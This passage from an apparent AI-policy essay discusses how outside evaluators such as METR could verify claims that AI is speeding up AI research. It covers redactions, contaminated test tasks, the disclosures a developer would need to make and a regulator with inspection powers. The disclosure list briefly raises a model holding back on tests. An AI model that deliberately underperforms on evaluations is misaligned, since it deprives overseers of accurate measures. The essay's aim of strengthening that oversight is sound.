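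First Proof's organisers could run the systems themselves because they tested public models. The models that matter most for a pause are internal, and testers would also need the developer's own scaffold, so they can't work without the developer's cooperation. METR's study at Anthropic is the best indication of what cooperation can achieve. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It saw internal data on unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to them.

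METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR showed some independence in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026).

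Suitable tasks are harder to find than they were for First Proof. A clean test of AI research needs withheld results about AI, and the companies under test hold many of the best ones. A company's own results may already be in its model's training data or in files its agents can read. An independent body could test each company's model on results from its rivals, but the rivals would have to trust that body with their trade secrets. University researchers could supply some tasks more easily, though probably few that need the largest computers.

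Whoever runs the test would need the developer to disclose at least:

- the exact model version, its knowledge cutoff and the results of a search of its training data for each answer
- the scaffold, with the source of any part written for these tasks
- every prompt and every message from a person during a run
- all the runs it started, including those it abandoned, with their costs and stopping rules
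- any training on similar tasks, and any signs that the model held back.

Claims that AI is speeding up research need similar detail. When Anthropic published a survey suggesting that a model had made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. Anthropic now reports how much of its AI research is done by AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

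Voluntary access may be enough for an early warning, but a developer could withdraw it just when the results began to make a pause likely. A binding rule would need a regulator with the legal power to inspect internal models and see unredacted evidence. This could be CAISI or a new body, with independent groups such as METR doing much of the testing. The regulator could keep the technical details secret and still publish the number of tasks, runs and successes, the human help in each condition, and whether any redaction affected the verdict.
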